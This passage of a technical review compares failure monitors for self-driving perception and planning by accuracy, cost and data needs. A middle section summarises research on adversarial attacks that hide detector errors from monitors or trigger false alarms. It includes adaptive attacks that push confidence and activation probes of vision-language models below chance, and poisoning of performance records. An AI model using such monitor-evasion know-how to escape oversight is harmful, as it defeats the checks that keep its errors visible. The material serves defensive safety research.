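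For the UniAD planner, the AUROC was 0.640 for Monte Carlo dropout, 0.815 for the ensemble, 0.824 for RiskMonitor-T and 0.903 for RiskMonitor-G. The difference between the ensemble and RiskMonitor-T was well within the margin of error. For the VAD planner, the ensemble scored 0.700 and the two RiskMonitors scored 0.851 and 0.907.

A simple rule sometimes beat the trained monitors. It raises an alarm when the planned path overlaps the planner's own prediction of where other road users will be. For the planner SparseDrive, at 50% recall, 73% of the rule's alarms were right, compared with 54% for RiskMonitor-G. At 70% recall, the figures were 15% and 37%. The rule is reliable when it finds an overlap, but it gives every other sample a score of zero, so it can't distinguish the remaining collisions from safe samples. The best choice therefore depends on how many failures the designers need to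 catch.

Xiong and colleagues also let the alarms trigger braking in a simulator. UniAD collided in 63.9% of runs without a monitor, 26.5% with RiskMonitor-T and 23.7% with RiskMonitor-G. The runs were all dangerous situations, and about half the samples were failures, so they provide little evidence about needless braking in ordinary traffic.

Advani and colleagues found that whether a monitor trained on internal features performs best can depend on which monitors it is compared with. They defined a failure of VAD as a planned path that strayed more than two metres on average from the human driver's path or caused a collision. A monitor trained on VAD's internal features had an AUROC of 0.844, higher than monitors that used only the vehicle's motion and driving command (0.753) or only the planned path and the command (0.815). But a monitor that used the motion, command and planned path together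 had an AUROC of 0.900.

The planned path helps to define this failure, which could give an unfair advantage to a monitor that uses the path as input. Advani and colleagues therefore also predicted contact with the road boundary, whose position was not an input to the monitor. The monitor with external information still scored higher, at 0.818 against 0.780. For passing within one metre of another road user, the two kinds of monitor scored the same, at about 0.70.

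A monitor can also score well by recognising difficult manoeuvres. When failure meant heading more than ten degrees away from the human driver's direction, the driving command alone predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On strongly curved paths, all the monitors performed close to chance.

Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, compared SelfOracle with FusionMonitor, a newer monitor for systems with separate perception, prediction, planning and control modules. FusionMonitor uses signals from all four modules over ten frames and is trained on simulated collisions to predict whether a crash will happen within three seconds. With thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, FusionMonitor flagged 47% of the dangerous frames in a highway scenario, and SelfOracle flagged 31%. At an intersection, FusionMonitor flagged 76%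 and SelfOracle 53%.

The result for the highway reversed when the researchers counted whole scenarios. If one warning before the crash was enough, SelfOracle caught 97% of the dangerous scenarios and FusionMonitor 81%. If the monitor had to raise ten warnings in a row, SelfOracle caught 12% and FusionMonitor 35%. SelfOracle's warnings were more scattered, which helps when one warning is enough. But a vehicle that brakes at every isolated warning would also make more unnecessary stops.

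### Whether combined monitors beat their best part

A combined monitor can catch more failures just by raising more alarms. Suppose two monitors each have 80% recall and a 30% false-alarm rate, and their mistakes are independent. If the vehicle reacts when either raises an alarm, recall rises to 96%, but the false-alarm rate rises to 51%. A fair test therefore compares the combination with the better of the two monitors at the same false-alarm rate, or compares their AUROC.

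RiskMonitor-G is the clearest success. On all four planners that Xiong and colleagues tested, its AUROC was 0.030 to 0.079 higher than RiskMonitor-T's and 0.117 to 0.191 higher than the overlap rule's. All these differences exceeded the margin of error.

Advani and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear benefit from combining sources. Adding internal features to the output-based monitor for LaneSegNet changed its AUROC from 0.825 to 0.811. For VAD, where failure meant only straying more than two metres on average, the AUROC went from 0.924 to 0.917. Training two LaneSegNet monitors separately and combining their scores raised the AUROC by 0.007, which is within the margin of error. When they rejected the riskiest 20% of frames, 32.9% of the remaining frames were failures with the output-based monitor and 32.8% with the combination.

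The two studies are compatible, since the outputs seem to contain most of the useful information in both. Xiong and colleagues gained a lot by adding explicit outputs to internal features, while Advani and colleagues gained nothing measurable by adding internal features to outputs. Activations could add more for missed objects, but neither study tested those.

Past experience and performance prediction can also work together. In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, a trained network estimates from the current images how likely the robot is to fail on a stretch of its route. The robot keeps a running belief for each stretch, expressed as log-odds:

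lₜ = log(pₜ / (1 − pₜ)) + lₜ₋₁ − l₀.

Here pₜ is the network's latest estimate and l₀ is the starting belief. If the starting probability of failure is 1% and the network estimates 20% on two successive visits, the belief rises to 20% after the first visit and about 86% after the second, because each estimate is far above the starting value. The formula treats the visits as independent evidence, so a network that misjudges the same harmless obstacle twice would make the robot much too cautious.

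The researchers compared this method with a record of how often the robot had failed on each stretch. In 100 simulated tasks, the method avoided 93% of catastrophic failures, such as collisions, and the record alone avoided 60%. The robot completed 97% of the tasks with the method and 83% with the record. A record can identify a dangerous place only after a failure there, whereas the network can recognise the danger beforehand. The study didn't test the network without the running belief, so it doesn't show whether combining the two works better than the network alone.

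Some combinations have no comparative results. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) fitted a Volkswagen ID.3 with one monitor that checks whether the camera and LiDAR models agree and another that looks for unfamiliar scenes. The first stopped the car when the camera model mistook a poster of a car for a truck and the LiDAR model did not. The second stopped it for a person lying in the road. Aslam and colleagues tested each monitor separately in staged scenes and did not count missed failures or false alarms, so there is no evidence yet that the pair catches more failures than the better monitor alone.

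## Whether an attacker can fool each approach

Most of the failures in these comparisons were accidents. A monitor that catches most accidental errors may still miss a deliberate one, because an attacker can search for errors that the monitor overlooks. The survey by Yatbaz and colleagues lists openness to adversarial attack as a weakness only of confidence-based introspection. Attackers can defeat confidence scores, sometimes almost completely, but experiments outside driving have also defeated monitors that read a network's internal activations.

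### What an attacker may know and want

Adversarial attacks, which alter an input to make a model fail, can be digital or physical. In a digital attack, the attacker changes the image after the camera has recorded it. Researchers usually limit how much each colour value can change on its scale of 0 to 255, and a change of 8 is hard for a person to see. In a physical attack, the attacker changes the scene itself, for example by sticking a printed patch on a stop sign. Physical attacks are the more realistic threat on the road because they need no access to the vehicle's computers. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on LiDAR, in which attackers send false laser pulses to the sensor. These pulses can make objects appear, disappear or move.

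Results also depend on what the attacker knows. Many studies assume the attacker knows everything about the detector but nothing about the monitor. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of both. This is a harder test because, as Kalita and Singh point out, methods for spotting attacks often look convincing until the attacker knows about them.

An attacker may want to cause an error, such as making the detector miss a pedestrian. The attacker may also want to hide that error from the monitor, because an alarm could still let the vehicle stop in time. Another aim is to trigger false alarms while the detector is working correctly, so that vehicles brake or hand control to the driver for no reason. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) distinguishes over-confidence attacks, which lower a model's uncertainty, from under-confidence attacks, which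 raise it. Against a confidence monitor, over-confidence attacks hide errors and under-confidence attacks cause false alarms.

### Confidence scores under attack

In an October 2026 study, Kalita and Singh attacked 14 networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. The attacker knew the network but did not try to fool a monitor. The table shows how well different scores separated unaltered images from attacked ones, measured by AUROC, for three limits on how much the attack could change each colour value.

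| Score | Limit of 2 | Limit of 4 | Limit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency of the prediction under small image changes | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Distance of internal features from those of training images | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Movement of internal features under small image changes | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

Softmax confidence did worse than chance because the attack made the networks very confident in the wrong class. Stronger attacks made images appear safer. A monitor could treat extreme confidence as a warning, which would give an AUROC of 0.977 at a limit of 8. But that rule would miss ordinary mistakes, which tend to have low confidence, and an attacker who knew about it could aim for a more moderate score.

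The scores based on internal features did far better, but nobody had tried to fool them. Kalita and Singh ran only one kind of adaptive attack, on four of the networks, and aimed it at the consistency score. When the attacker ignored that score, the attack changed 98% of predictions at a limit of 4 and 100% at a limit of 8. When the attacker gave most weight to keeping the prediction stable, the score's AUROC fell to 0.09 and 0.05, but the attack changed only 6% and 9% of predictions. An attacker who balanced the two aims changed 70% and 86% of predictions while lowering the AUROC to 0.67. Kalita and Singh did not test stronger adaptive attacks and do not claim that the score is robust.

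An attacker can also change a model's confidence without changing its predictions. The attack in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) lowered an image classifier's confidence in correct predictions and raised it for incorrect ones. Every prediction stayed the same, so checking accuracy would not reveal the attack. A vehicle facing such an attack would get false alarms on correct detections and no alarms on incorrect ones.

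*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) extended this to models that answer questions about images. The researchers tested seven confidence signals on four models and three sets of questions, and the attack had to leave the full wording of each answer unchanged. Without an attack, the median AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was between 0.72 and 0.83. With an attacker who knew which answers were right, it fell to 0.09 or lower in every combination of model and question set. A real attacker would rarely know that. When the attacker had to guess from the model's own confidence, the AUROC for the two signals that the researchers could test fairly was between 0.26 and 0.46, still worse than chance.

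The researchers set one monitor's threshold so that it accepted 10% of incorrect answers in normal use. Under attack, it accepted up to 84.8% of the incorrect answers it had previously rejected.

Combining several models does not by itself stop an attacker. Khanmohammadi and colleagues report that the 2021 attack also worked against ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), an ensemble trained on adversarial examples still gave confidence above 90% to attacked images that belonged to none of the known classes.

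None of these experiments involved an object detector. Detectors make the attacker's task easier because hiding an object also removes its score, so the attacker can evade a monitor of reported scores without knowing that it exists. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, tested patches on images of people, including street scenes recorded by Waymo's vehicles. They inserted the patches digitally and counted only images in which the detector still found the person behind a plain grey patch. On the Waymo images, the patch defeated the detector YOLO11s 86.1% of the time. The detector drew no box in 81.5% of the images and put the box in the wrong place in another 4.6%.

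Liang and colleagues regard a missing box as the only one of these failures that later software can detect. That is true in their test, where every image contains exactly one person, but in traffic the number of people isn't known in advance. They are right to worry about misplaced boxes too. The patch defeated GDINO-Base, a detector that looks for objects described in words, on 40.2% of the Waymo images, and only 1.4% had no box. In the other successful attacks, the detector drew a box around the patch or somewhere else, with a score above its usual cut-off.

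### Whether learned monitors share the weakness

A monitor that predicts errors from the detector's activations doesn't rely on the detector's confidence, but an attack on the detector also changes the monitor's input, because the activations come from the altered image. The attacker must, however, find a single change to the image that both causes an error and avoids triggering the monitor. Only experiments can show how much protection this gives.

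Learning from internal signals helps when the attacker isn't also trying to fool the monitor. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) trained a small network to predict from a classifier's logits whether its answer was right. The small network was much better than softmax confidence at detecting ordinary errors, unfamiliar images and adversarial inputs. Logits contain information that softmax discards. For example, adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a monitor that reads only the probabilities can't detect the shift.

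That monitor was trained on adversarial examples, however, and the study names the need for them as one of its main drawbacks. Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, trained their system on five types of attack and tested it on the same five. It reached an AUROC of 0.921 on small photographs, but they list physical and adaptive attacks as remaining risks. Monitors such as LFA and TRIM learn from objects that a detector missed in ordinary recordings, so they have no examples of the patterns that an attack produces unless designers add attacked frames to the training data.

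*AD²* (2026) applies a learned attack detector to driving, using it to find interfering signals that an attacker injects into a simulated car's camera images. The study assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and argues that an adaptive attack would need very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, which are hard to produce amid background noise. This argument may hold for injected signals, but it doesn't apply to a printed patch. Detecting attacks is also a different task from introspection, which aims to detect driving errors, because an attack may not affect the driving and most driving errors involve no attack.

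The closest adaptive test of activation monitoring comes from outside driving. The signals that Khanmohammadi and colleagues attacked included probes, small models trained on a network's internal states to predict whether its answer is right. LFA works on the same principle. The attack drove the probes below chance too. The researchers then trained probes to withstand the attack, but these became more robust only by losing the information that made them useful.

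They also tried a separate model that checked the question, image and answer directly. It worked well against attackers who had no access to it, less well against those who could send it queries, and very poorly against those who knew its internal workings. The network that Yang and colleagues trained to find missed cars is similarly separate, because it uses the camera image instead of the detector's activations. Separation may therefore protect a monitor only until attackers obtain a copy, which is hard to prevent when the same software runs in thousands of vehicles.

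Khanmohammadi and colleagues let the attacker adjust every pixel, while a patch on a sign covers a small area and has to work from a moving vehicle. Their attacker also left the model's answers unchanged, whereas someone attacking a vehicle would usually want to cause an error as well as fool the monitor. The experiment shows that reading activations doesn't by itself protect a monitor, but it can't show how often a driving monitor would fail.

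There appears to be no published test of an attack on a monitor trained on a driving detector's failures, so it is unknown how well Keser and Knoll's monitor would withstand one. The survey doesn't mention attacks on performance-based introspection, which more likely reflects a lack of testing than resistance to attack.

### Attacks on stored experience

An activation memory reads the live input, so an attacker can influence it just as they can influence a trained monitor. One of the scores in Kalita and Singh's table works much like such a memory, because it measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. Its AUROC rose from 0.723 to 0.875 as the attack grew stronger, while softmax confidence became useless. Strong attacks apparently move the features further from those of the training images. Boughdiri and colleagues caution that such distance scores often work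 less well with deeper networks and more complex images.

The adaptive attack in that study didn't target the distance score. An attacker who knew about an activation memory would try to cause an error whose activations resemble a stored success. The table therefore supports activation memories only against attackers who don't know about them.

This score also shows that a monitor's family in the survey is only a loose guide to its exposure to attack. In the confidence family, Yatbaz and colleagues include a score based on the same kind of distance, and they note that its designers tested it on adversarial inputs. Whether an attacker can fool a monitor depends more on which signals it uses, and whether the attacker can alter them, than on its family.

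A performance record that the vehicle looks up by location doesn't use the current image, so a patch attached to a stop sign this morning can't change a record made last month. The record can't help detect the patch either, because it gives the same estimate for that place with and without the attack. Its AUROC for telling attacked frames from clean ones there would be 0.5. An attacker who only wants to cause an error doesn't need to fool the record.

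The record is more vulnerable while operators are still gathering it. In the earlier example, the detector had succeeded in 5 of 8 observations at a crossing, which gave a 0.48 probability that perception was failing there. Adding four false successes would lower that probability to 0.17. A vehicle that treats a wrong offer of autonomy as three times as bad as a wrong denial would then switch from denying autonomy to offering it. Adding four false failures instead would raise the probability to 0.90, and even a vehicle that weighs both mistakes equally would deny autonomy there. Four false successes would have less effect on a longer record. With 50 successes in 80 observations, they would lower the probability from 0.33 to about 0.22.

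Planting false observations may be hard. In the Milton Keynes experiment, a laser scanner supplied the correct answers, so hiding a pedestrian from the camera alone would correctly add a failure to the record. If the attacker hid the pedestrian from both sensors, the record would gain no observation, and the place would look better than it should. Operators can limit the damage by collecting observations on many days and with several vehicles, since an attacker would then have to be present more often.

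An attacker could also exploit how the vehicle looks up the record. If it searches by location, a false GPS position would make it retrieve the record for the wrong place. If it searches by appearance, an attacker can again influence the result through the live scene.

### When uncertainty reveals an attack

A detector's uncertainty can also help reveal an attack. *APRICOT* (2019) used photographs of printed patches in real scenes to test whether uncertainty could identify the false objects that the patches produced. Patches caused 273 of the 4,428 detections. Uncertainty was an effective sign of these false objects, and adding a second signal that needed extra training improved the results only slightly. The study suggests that many of these detections were borderline, since the patches often failed to produce the intended class. The method can't reveal a patch that hides an object.

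Hallyburton and colleagues found a similar effect with LiDAR. Their network estimates which areas around a vehicle the sensor can see and measures uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. Attacks missing from its training data raised the uncertainty significantly, so the researchers propose using high uncertainty as an alarm. The attacker could add up to 150 false points, fewer than attackers had added in earlier studies. The network maps visibility and doesn't detect road users, so the result is only indirect evidence about monitors for LiDAR detectors.

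The strongest evidence against the survey's claim is *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which uses disagreement among detectors to recover objects that a patch has hidden. The system generates ten versions of a camera detector for every frame. A patch rarely suppresses an object equally in all ten, so they tend to disagree more about a hidden object than about a phantom object in a normal scene. Strong disagreement about a low-confidence detection is therefore a sign that it may be a real object under attack, and AdROD uses this sign to decide which doubtful detections to keep.

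Wu and colleagues tested AdROD outdoors with a printed patch on a stop sign, while a vehicle with a camera approached from 20 metres. An attack succeeded on a frame if the detector missed the sign, misclassified it or located it badly. Against the unprotected detector, the patch had no effect beyond 12 metres, but it succeeded on 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and on all frames between 8 and 4 metres. With AdROD, the average success rate over the whole approach was 2.5%. AdROD was less effective with a different camera on a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h, where it reduced the success rates of two patches from 76% to 31% and from 72% to 22%.

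These results seem to contradict the successful attacks on ensembles, but another experiment by Wu and colleagues helps explain the difference. On a set of stop-sign photographs, a patch attack succeeded against the unprotected detector 73% of the time. It still succeeded 61% of the time against ten detectors that differed only in their weights, even when the system kept every object that any of them found. The rate dropped to 20% when each detector also received a differently scrambled version of the image. Disagreement reveals an attack only if the models don't share the same weakness, and the models in ordinary ensembles often share one.

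Wu and colleagues also tested AdROD against adaptive attacks. The attacker knew the entire design and could generate similar detectors, but didn't know the random numbers that determine the detectors for each frame. The attack's success rate rose from 19.5% to at most 25.7%. When the attacker also tried to reduce the disagreement, the attack became less successful in every setting tested. As with Kalita and Singh's consistency score, causing the error conflicted with concealing it.

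Testing with an attacker who knows about the defence gives much better evidence than testing with an unaware one, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on an attacker's success. Attackers who prepared against ten sample detectors did worse than those who prepared against two, although they had more information about the defence. Wu and colleagues explain that preparing against ten is a harder problem to solve. A more capable attacker might therefore get further.

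A second version of AdROD tracks each object from frame to frame instead of constantly checking for disagreement between detectors, and switches on the extra detectors when an object abruptly disappears for three frames. In the outdoor test, this form of inconsistency-based introspection limited the patch to an average success rate of 5.8%. It works because the detector usually finds the sign before the patch takes effect. If the detector never finds the object, there is no disappearance to trigger the extra detectors.

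Both versions try to repair the detector's output, so the published success rates are not a monitor's recall or false-alarm rate. Both versions also address only attacks on real objects. Wu and colleagues say that fake objects, such as phantom road signs, would need other defences, for example checking whether the object exists or makes sense in the scene.

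## What each approach costs to build and run

AdROD generates ten versions of the detector for every frame, which is a heavy load for a computer that also has to plan a path and steer. Yatbaz and colleagues argue in their survey that a monitor should respond quickly without taking resources from the driving software. They rank performance prediction as needing the most computation of the four families, and past experience and confidence scores without sampling as needing little, but few studies report the figures needed to check this.

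The survey's table on classification nevertheless calls activation-pattern monitoring, a past-experience method, "computationally complex". The two descriptions differ because they apply to different methods. A performance record needs only two numbers per place, while activation-pattern monitoring may have to compare thousands of numbers with thousands of stored cases.

Besides computation, designers have to consider the delay that a monitor adds to each frame, the memory it uses, the labelled data it needs and the work of keeping it up to date.

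### A time budget for one camera

A camera that records 10 frames per second delivers a new image every 100 ms. Suppose one processor does all the work in sequence. The detector takes 40 ms, and tracking and planning take another 40 ms, which leaves 20 ms for the monitor.

The other times in this example are also assumptions: 0.01 ms to read a score, 1 ms to summarise the activations, 0.2 ms to run the monitor head (the small network that turns the summary into a probability of failure), and 0.5 ms per pass to match the boxes when the detector runs several times. The combined result replaces the normal output, so ten passes add only nine to the one the vehicle would run anyway.

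| Monitor | Calculation | Time added | Total per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading of a score | 0.01 | 0.01 ms | 80.01 ms |
| Small monitor head | 1 + 0.2 | 1.2 ms | 81.2 ms |
| Five ensemble members | 4 × 40 + 5 × 0.5 | 162.5 ms | 242.5 ms |
| Ten dropout passes | 9 × 40 + 10 × 0.5 | 365 ms | 445 ms |

The confidence score and the monitor head fit easily within the available processing time. With the ensemble, the vehicle could process only about four frames per second, and with dropout about two. At 50 km/h, the vehicle would travel 5 metres during the 365 ms that dropout adds.

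Designers can reduce these times. If the detector uses dropout only in its final layers, the earlier layers need to run only once. If those earlier layers take 30 of the 40 ms, ten passes take 30 + 10 × 10 = 130 ms. Dropout then adds 95 ms including the matching, which is still too much. Five processors could run the ensemble in parallel and add only 2.5 ms, but the vehicle would need five times as much detection hardware.

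In this time budget, performance prediction takes little longer than reading a confidence score and far less time than sampling, but it isn't always so fast. Yatbaz and colleagues note that the network Yang and colleagues built to find missed cars works much like an object detector. If that network also took 40 ms, it would need twice the time available.

### What published timings leave out

Recent activation monitors are small. Keser and Knoll report that LFA has 1.8 million parameters (the numbers a network learns), compared with 11.2 million for earlier activation monitors. At 4 bytes per parameter, that is about 7 MB instead of 45 MB. The larger figure is for monitors that use a ResNet-18 network to process the last layer's full map. Elsewhere, however, Keser and Knoll say their versions of these monitors average each channel first, which would leave no map to process, so the saving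 may not apply to the versions they tested.

Keser and Knoll also report that all these monitors run in under a millisecond, but they publish no timings of their own. They instead cite a 2024 paper, which can't have timed LFA because LFA appeared two years later. The claim is plausible for such a small network but still needs to be confirmed by measurement.

Yatbaz and colleagues publish timings for TRIM. The best version has 418,817 parameters, and its head takes 0.159 ms on a CPU. Using four frames instead of one accounts for only 0.052 ms of this. The 0.159 ms excludes extracting the activations from the detector, summarising them and moving data between processors. Summarising takes less than 1 ms on an RTX 5090, a powerful desktop graphics card, so it could take up to six times as long as the head. A vehicle's computer may be slower.

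These exclusions matter because the activations are far larger than their summary. Suppose a detector with LFA's four layers processes an image of 1,280 by 720 pixels at full size. The earliest layer has 256 channels on a grid of 320 by 180 cells, or about 14.7 million numbers. All four layers contain about 28 million, or 111 MB at 4 bytes each. Copying them to another processor at 10 GB per second would take 11 ms, more than half the time available for the monitor. If the graphics processor averages each channel first, only 3,840 numbers have to be copied, which takes negligible time.

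LiDAR monitors have a similar problem, because the early layers that help them most also take the most computation to process. The multi-layer monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues proposed in 2024 therefore averages the early and middle maps down to a common grid before stacking them with the last layer. This limits the computation but discards some of the fine detail in the early layers.

### A learned monitor against repeated sampling

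Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, compared the accuracy and cost of a learned monitor, Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble. The task was stereo depth estimation, in which a network called GA-Net estimates distances from the images of two cameras. The learned monitor, which they call an introspection function, uses the raw images to predict where GA-Net's depth estimates will be wrong. A pixel counted as a failure if its estimated depth was off by more than 1 metre.

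Dropout used three passes and the ensemble three networks. Both methods produce an average depth for each pixel and a standard deviation σ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = 1 − erf(1 / (√2 σ)),

where erf is the error function and σ is in metres. A standard deviation of 0.5 metres gives a probability of about 5%, and 1 metre gives about 32%.

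All the data came from a driving simulator. The familiar test used new routes through the city that supplied the training data for the depth network and the monitor, while the unfamiliar test used a neighbourhood that was not in the training data for either.

| Method | Recall, familiar | Recall, unfamiliar | F1, familiar | F1, unfamiliar | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned monitor | 0.870 | 0.816 | 0.687 | 0.652 | 16.7 ms | 17 MB |
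| Ensemble | 0.853 | 0.827 | 0.720 | 0.720 | 244.9 ms | 222 MB |
| Dropout | 0.800 | 0.812 | 0.626 | 0.672 | 244.8 ms | 222 MB |

Recall in this table seems to be an average over failed and correct pixels, not the share of failures caught. An untuned version of dropout flagged almost no failures, but its published recall was still 0.50, the same average that a monitor would get if it never raised an alarm.

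The learned monitor had the highest recall in the familiar city, but the ensemble had the highest F1 score in both places. In the unfamiliar neighbourhood, the learned monitor's F1 score fell below that of dropout. The learned monitor's predicted probabilities fitted the actual failures best in both tests. When Rabiee and Biswas averaged three learned monitors in the neighbourhood, the results changed only slightly. The main argument for the learned monitor is therefore its cost.

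The learned monitor took about one fifteenth of the time and one thirteenth of the memory that the other methods needed. But it doesn't estimate depth, so the robot still has to run GA-Net, whereas the ensemble provides both depth and uncertainty. The ensemble's three passes take 245 ms. If each pass takes the same time, GA-Net alone takes about 82 ms, and GA-Net and the monitor together take about 98 ms. The ensemble therefore takes about 2.5 times as long as the two together, not 15 times. With a camera at 10 frames per second, GA-Net and the monitor can just finish before the next frame arrives, but the ensemble can't.

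### How storage and lookup grow

For a memory of places, the storage needed is

storage = (route length / spacing) × conditions × bytes per entry.

Suppose a performance record has an entry every 10 metres for each of eight combinations of weather and light, and each entry holds two 4-byte numbers. A 100 km route needs 10,000 × 8 × 8 bytes, or 0.64 MB, and a road network of 100,000 km needs 640 MB. The software can calculate which entry it needs from the vehicle's position, so lookup time doesn't depend on the length of the route.

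Lookup by appearance needs much more space. If each entry holds 500 visual features of 32 bytes each, it takes up 16,000 bytes instead of 8. The 100 km route then needs 1.28 GB and the road network 1.28 TB. GPS can restrict the search to nearby views, so lookup time depends on how many views the system stores for each place, not on the length of the route.

A lookup in an activation memory cannot use the vehicle's position to narrow the search. The lookup in the TRIM experiments compares each new frame with 19,467 error-free frames from about three hours of driving. At 3,200 numbers per frame, the stored frames take up 249 MB, and a full search calculates about 62 million differences for each new frame. The trained head that uses the same statistics from four frames takes up 2.3 MB and needs 2.31 million arithmetic operations. Here past experience needs far more memory and computation than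 performance prediction, the reverse of the survey's ranking.

Designers can shrink such a memory by summarising its frames with a box of the kind Henzinger and colleagues use. The box would store only a minimum and a maximum for each of the 3,200 numbers, so it would take up about 26 KB however many frames it summarised. The survey also describes a classifier that keeps its memory at a fixed size by forgetting some old examples as it asks a person to label new ones. A driving monitor that did this would need to keep rare but dangerous cases.

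The number of lookups per frame matters too. Cheng and colleagues, who introduced the on/off-pattern monitor, expected it to apply directly to detectors such as YOLO, which divides the image into a grid and proposes objects for each cell. A 13-by-13 grid could then require 169 lookups per frame.

### What engineers must label or drive first

The table compares the preparation that each kind of monitor needs.

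| Monitor | Before first use | After a detector update |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence score | A threshold | Check the threshold |
| Calibrated score | A labelled validation set | Fit the correction again |
| Dropout | A detector with dropout layers, and labelled data for tuning | Tune again |
| Ensemble | Several trained detectors, and labelled data for tuning | Train every member again |
| Trained monitor | Labelled frames that include enough failures | Relabel the failures and retrain |
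| Activation memory | The detector's labelled training data | Store the new activations |
| Performance record | Repeated drives, with correct answers from people or another sensor | Reprocess saved recordings or drive again |

Designers can use a plain confidence score from the first day, but they need labelled data to know how many errors a given threshold will catch. To use sampling, Rabiee and Biswas had to add dropout layers to GA-Net and train it with them, although Yatbaz and colleagues say in their survey that sampling requires no change to the base network. Rabiee and Biswas also had to tune both sampling methods on data with known depths. Without tuning, the ensemble's recall in the familiar city fell from 0.853 to 0.572.

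A trained monitor needs examples of failure, and these become scarcer as detectors improve. Keser and Knoll set aside 20% of KITTI's 7,481 labelled images, about 1,500, to train their monitors, so they couldn't use those images to train the detector. If the detector in the TRIM experiments had failed a tenth as often, collecting the same number of failures would have taken about 225,000 labelled training frames instead of 22,507.

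Some robots can label their own failures. Rabiee and Biswas compared one stereo system's depth estimates with those of a depth camera and collected about 120,000 frames over 1.4 km without human labelling. They suggest fitting expensive sensors to only part of a fleet, or checking a fast algorithm against a slower, more accurate one after the drive. A robot can also use later observations to correct earlier estimates. Any error in the reference sensor's output would produce a wrong label. Rabiee and Biswas left object detection for future work.

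An activation memory needs less new data, because engineers can build it from the detector's own training images. A performance record needs the most driving. At the strictest setting in the earlier example, each place needed 13 successes in a row. Keeping separate records for eight conditions would raise the requirement to 104 correctly detected pedestrians at every place, which could take years on a quiet road. Designers could pool the conditions to save driving, but good results in daylight could then hide failures at night.

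Updating the detector adds more work. Rahman and colleagues designed their mAP monitor assuming that the detector's weights stay fixed. Rabiee and Biswas say engineers must retrain a learned monitor whenever the perception system changes, but expect that they can start from the existing monitor after a small update. The ground-truth boxes remain valid, so engineers only have to find which objects the new detector misses. Running the new detector on the 22,507 TRIM frames would take 15 minutes at 40 ms per frame.

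A performance record can go out of date even if the detector stays the same, because roadworks and weather change how well perception works at a place. Ordinary trips can supply new observations only if the vehicles carry a sensor good enough to check the detector. Otherwise the operator has to pay for further drives or for people to label the recordings.

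## How far each approach depends on what it has seen before

A performance record contains no information about a street where nobody has tested the detector. Yatbaz and colleagues list this limit to a "known prior" as a weakness of past experience. Software can check whether a record has any observations for a place, even before the vehicle sets off. Confidence scores and trained monitors also depend on earlier data, but their limits are harder to detect because they produce a normal-looking number for every frame, however little the frame resembles the training data.

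Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023) show in *Defensive Perception* that confidence scores can be misleading when inputs differ from the training data. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. Its performance fell by more than 90%, but its confidence fell by only 14%. Confidence still tended to be lower where the network made more errors, with a rank correlation of about 0.84. But because confidence fell so little, a threshold chosen for upright digits could easily have accepted most of the wrong answers.

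Uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout followed the errors more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Vogt and colleagues also tested it on networks that label every pixel of a street scene, trained only on daytime or only on clear-weather images. The correlation was 0.77 at night, compared with 0.68 by day, and 0.71 in rain and 0.66 in snow, compared with 0.74 in clear weather. Uncertainty can therefore remain informative outside the training conditions. The researchers conclude from the correlations being below 1 that it tends to underestimate the error. But a rank correlation measures only order, so it can't show whether the estimates are too low, or whether a threshold chosen by day would work at night.

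### A place the vehicle has never visited

Gurău and colleagues give every new place the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). With a required success rate of 0.6, the probability that perception is failing at an unvisited place is

P(θ ≤ 0.6) = ∫₀^0.6 1 dθ = 0.60.

When both kinds of mistake cost 1, offering autonomy has an expected loss of 0.60 and denying it 0.40, so the vehicle denies autonomy. If the detector then finds one pedestrian correctly, the record becomes Beta(2, 1), and

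P(θ ≤ 0.6) = ∫₀^0.6 2θ dθ = 0.36.

The vehicle now offers autonomy, on the evidence of a single pedestrian.

The initial denial of autonomy depends on the settings, so it isn't a built-in caution about unknown places. Under a uniform prior, the probability of failure at an unvisited place always equals the required success rate τ. If designers lowered τ to 0.4, the vehicle would offer autonomy on streets it had never visited.

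The choice of prior matters just as much. The table compares three priors, with τ = 0.6 and equal costs.

| Prior | Mean success rate | P(failing), no visits | P(failing), one success | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.36 | Deny, then offer after one success |
| Optimistic, Beta(8, 2) | 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.05 | Offer from the start |
| Cautious, Beta(2, 8) | 0.2 | Over 0.99 | 0.99 | Deny until ten successes in a row |

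Designers could justify the optimistic prior if the detector succeeds about 80% of the time elsewhere, since a new street probably resembles the old ones. But the vehicle would then offer autonomy at the entrance to every tunnel it hasn't visited. The cautious prior avoids this, but the vehicle takes longer to start offering autonomy on new roads.

A simpler safeguard is to require a minimum number of observations before the vehicle uses the probability. The record already contains the number of observations, which is α + β − 2 when the prior is uniform. The earlier crossing with 5 successes in 8 observations had a 0.48 probability of failure, not far from the 0.60 for an unvisited place, which has no observations.

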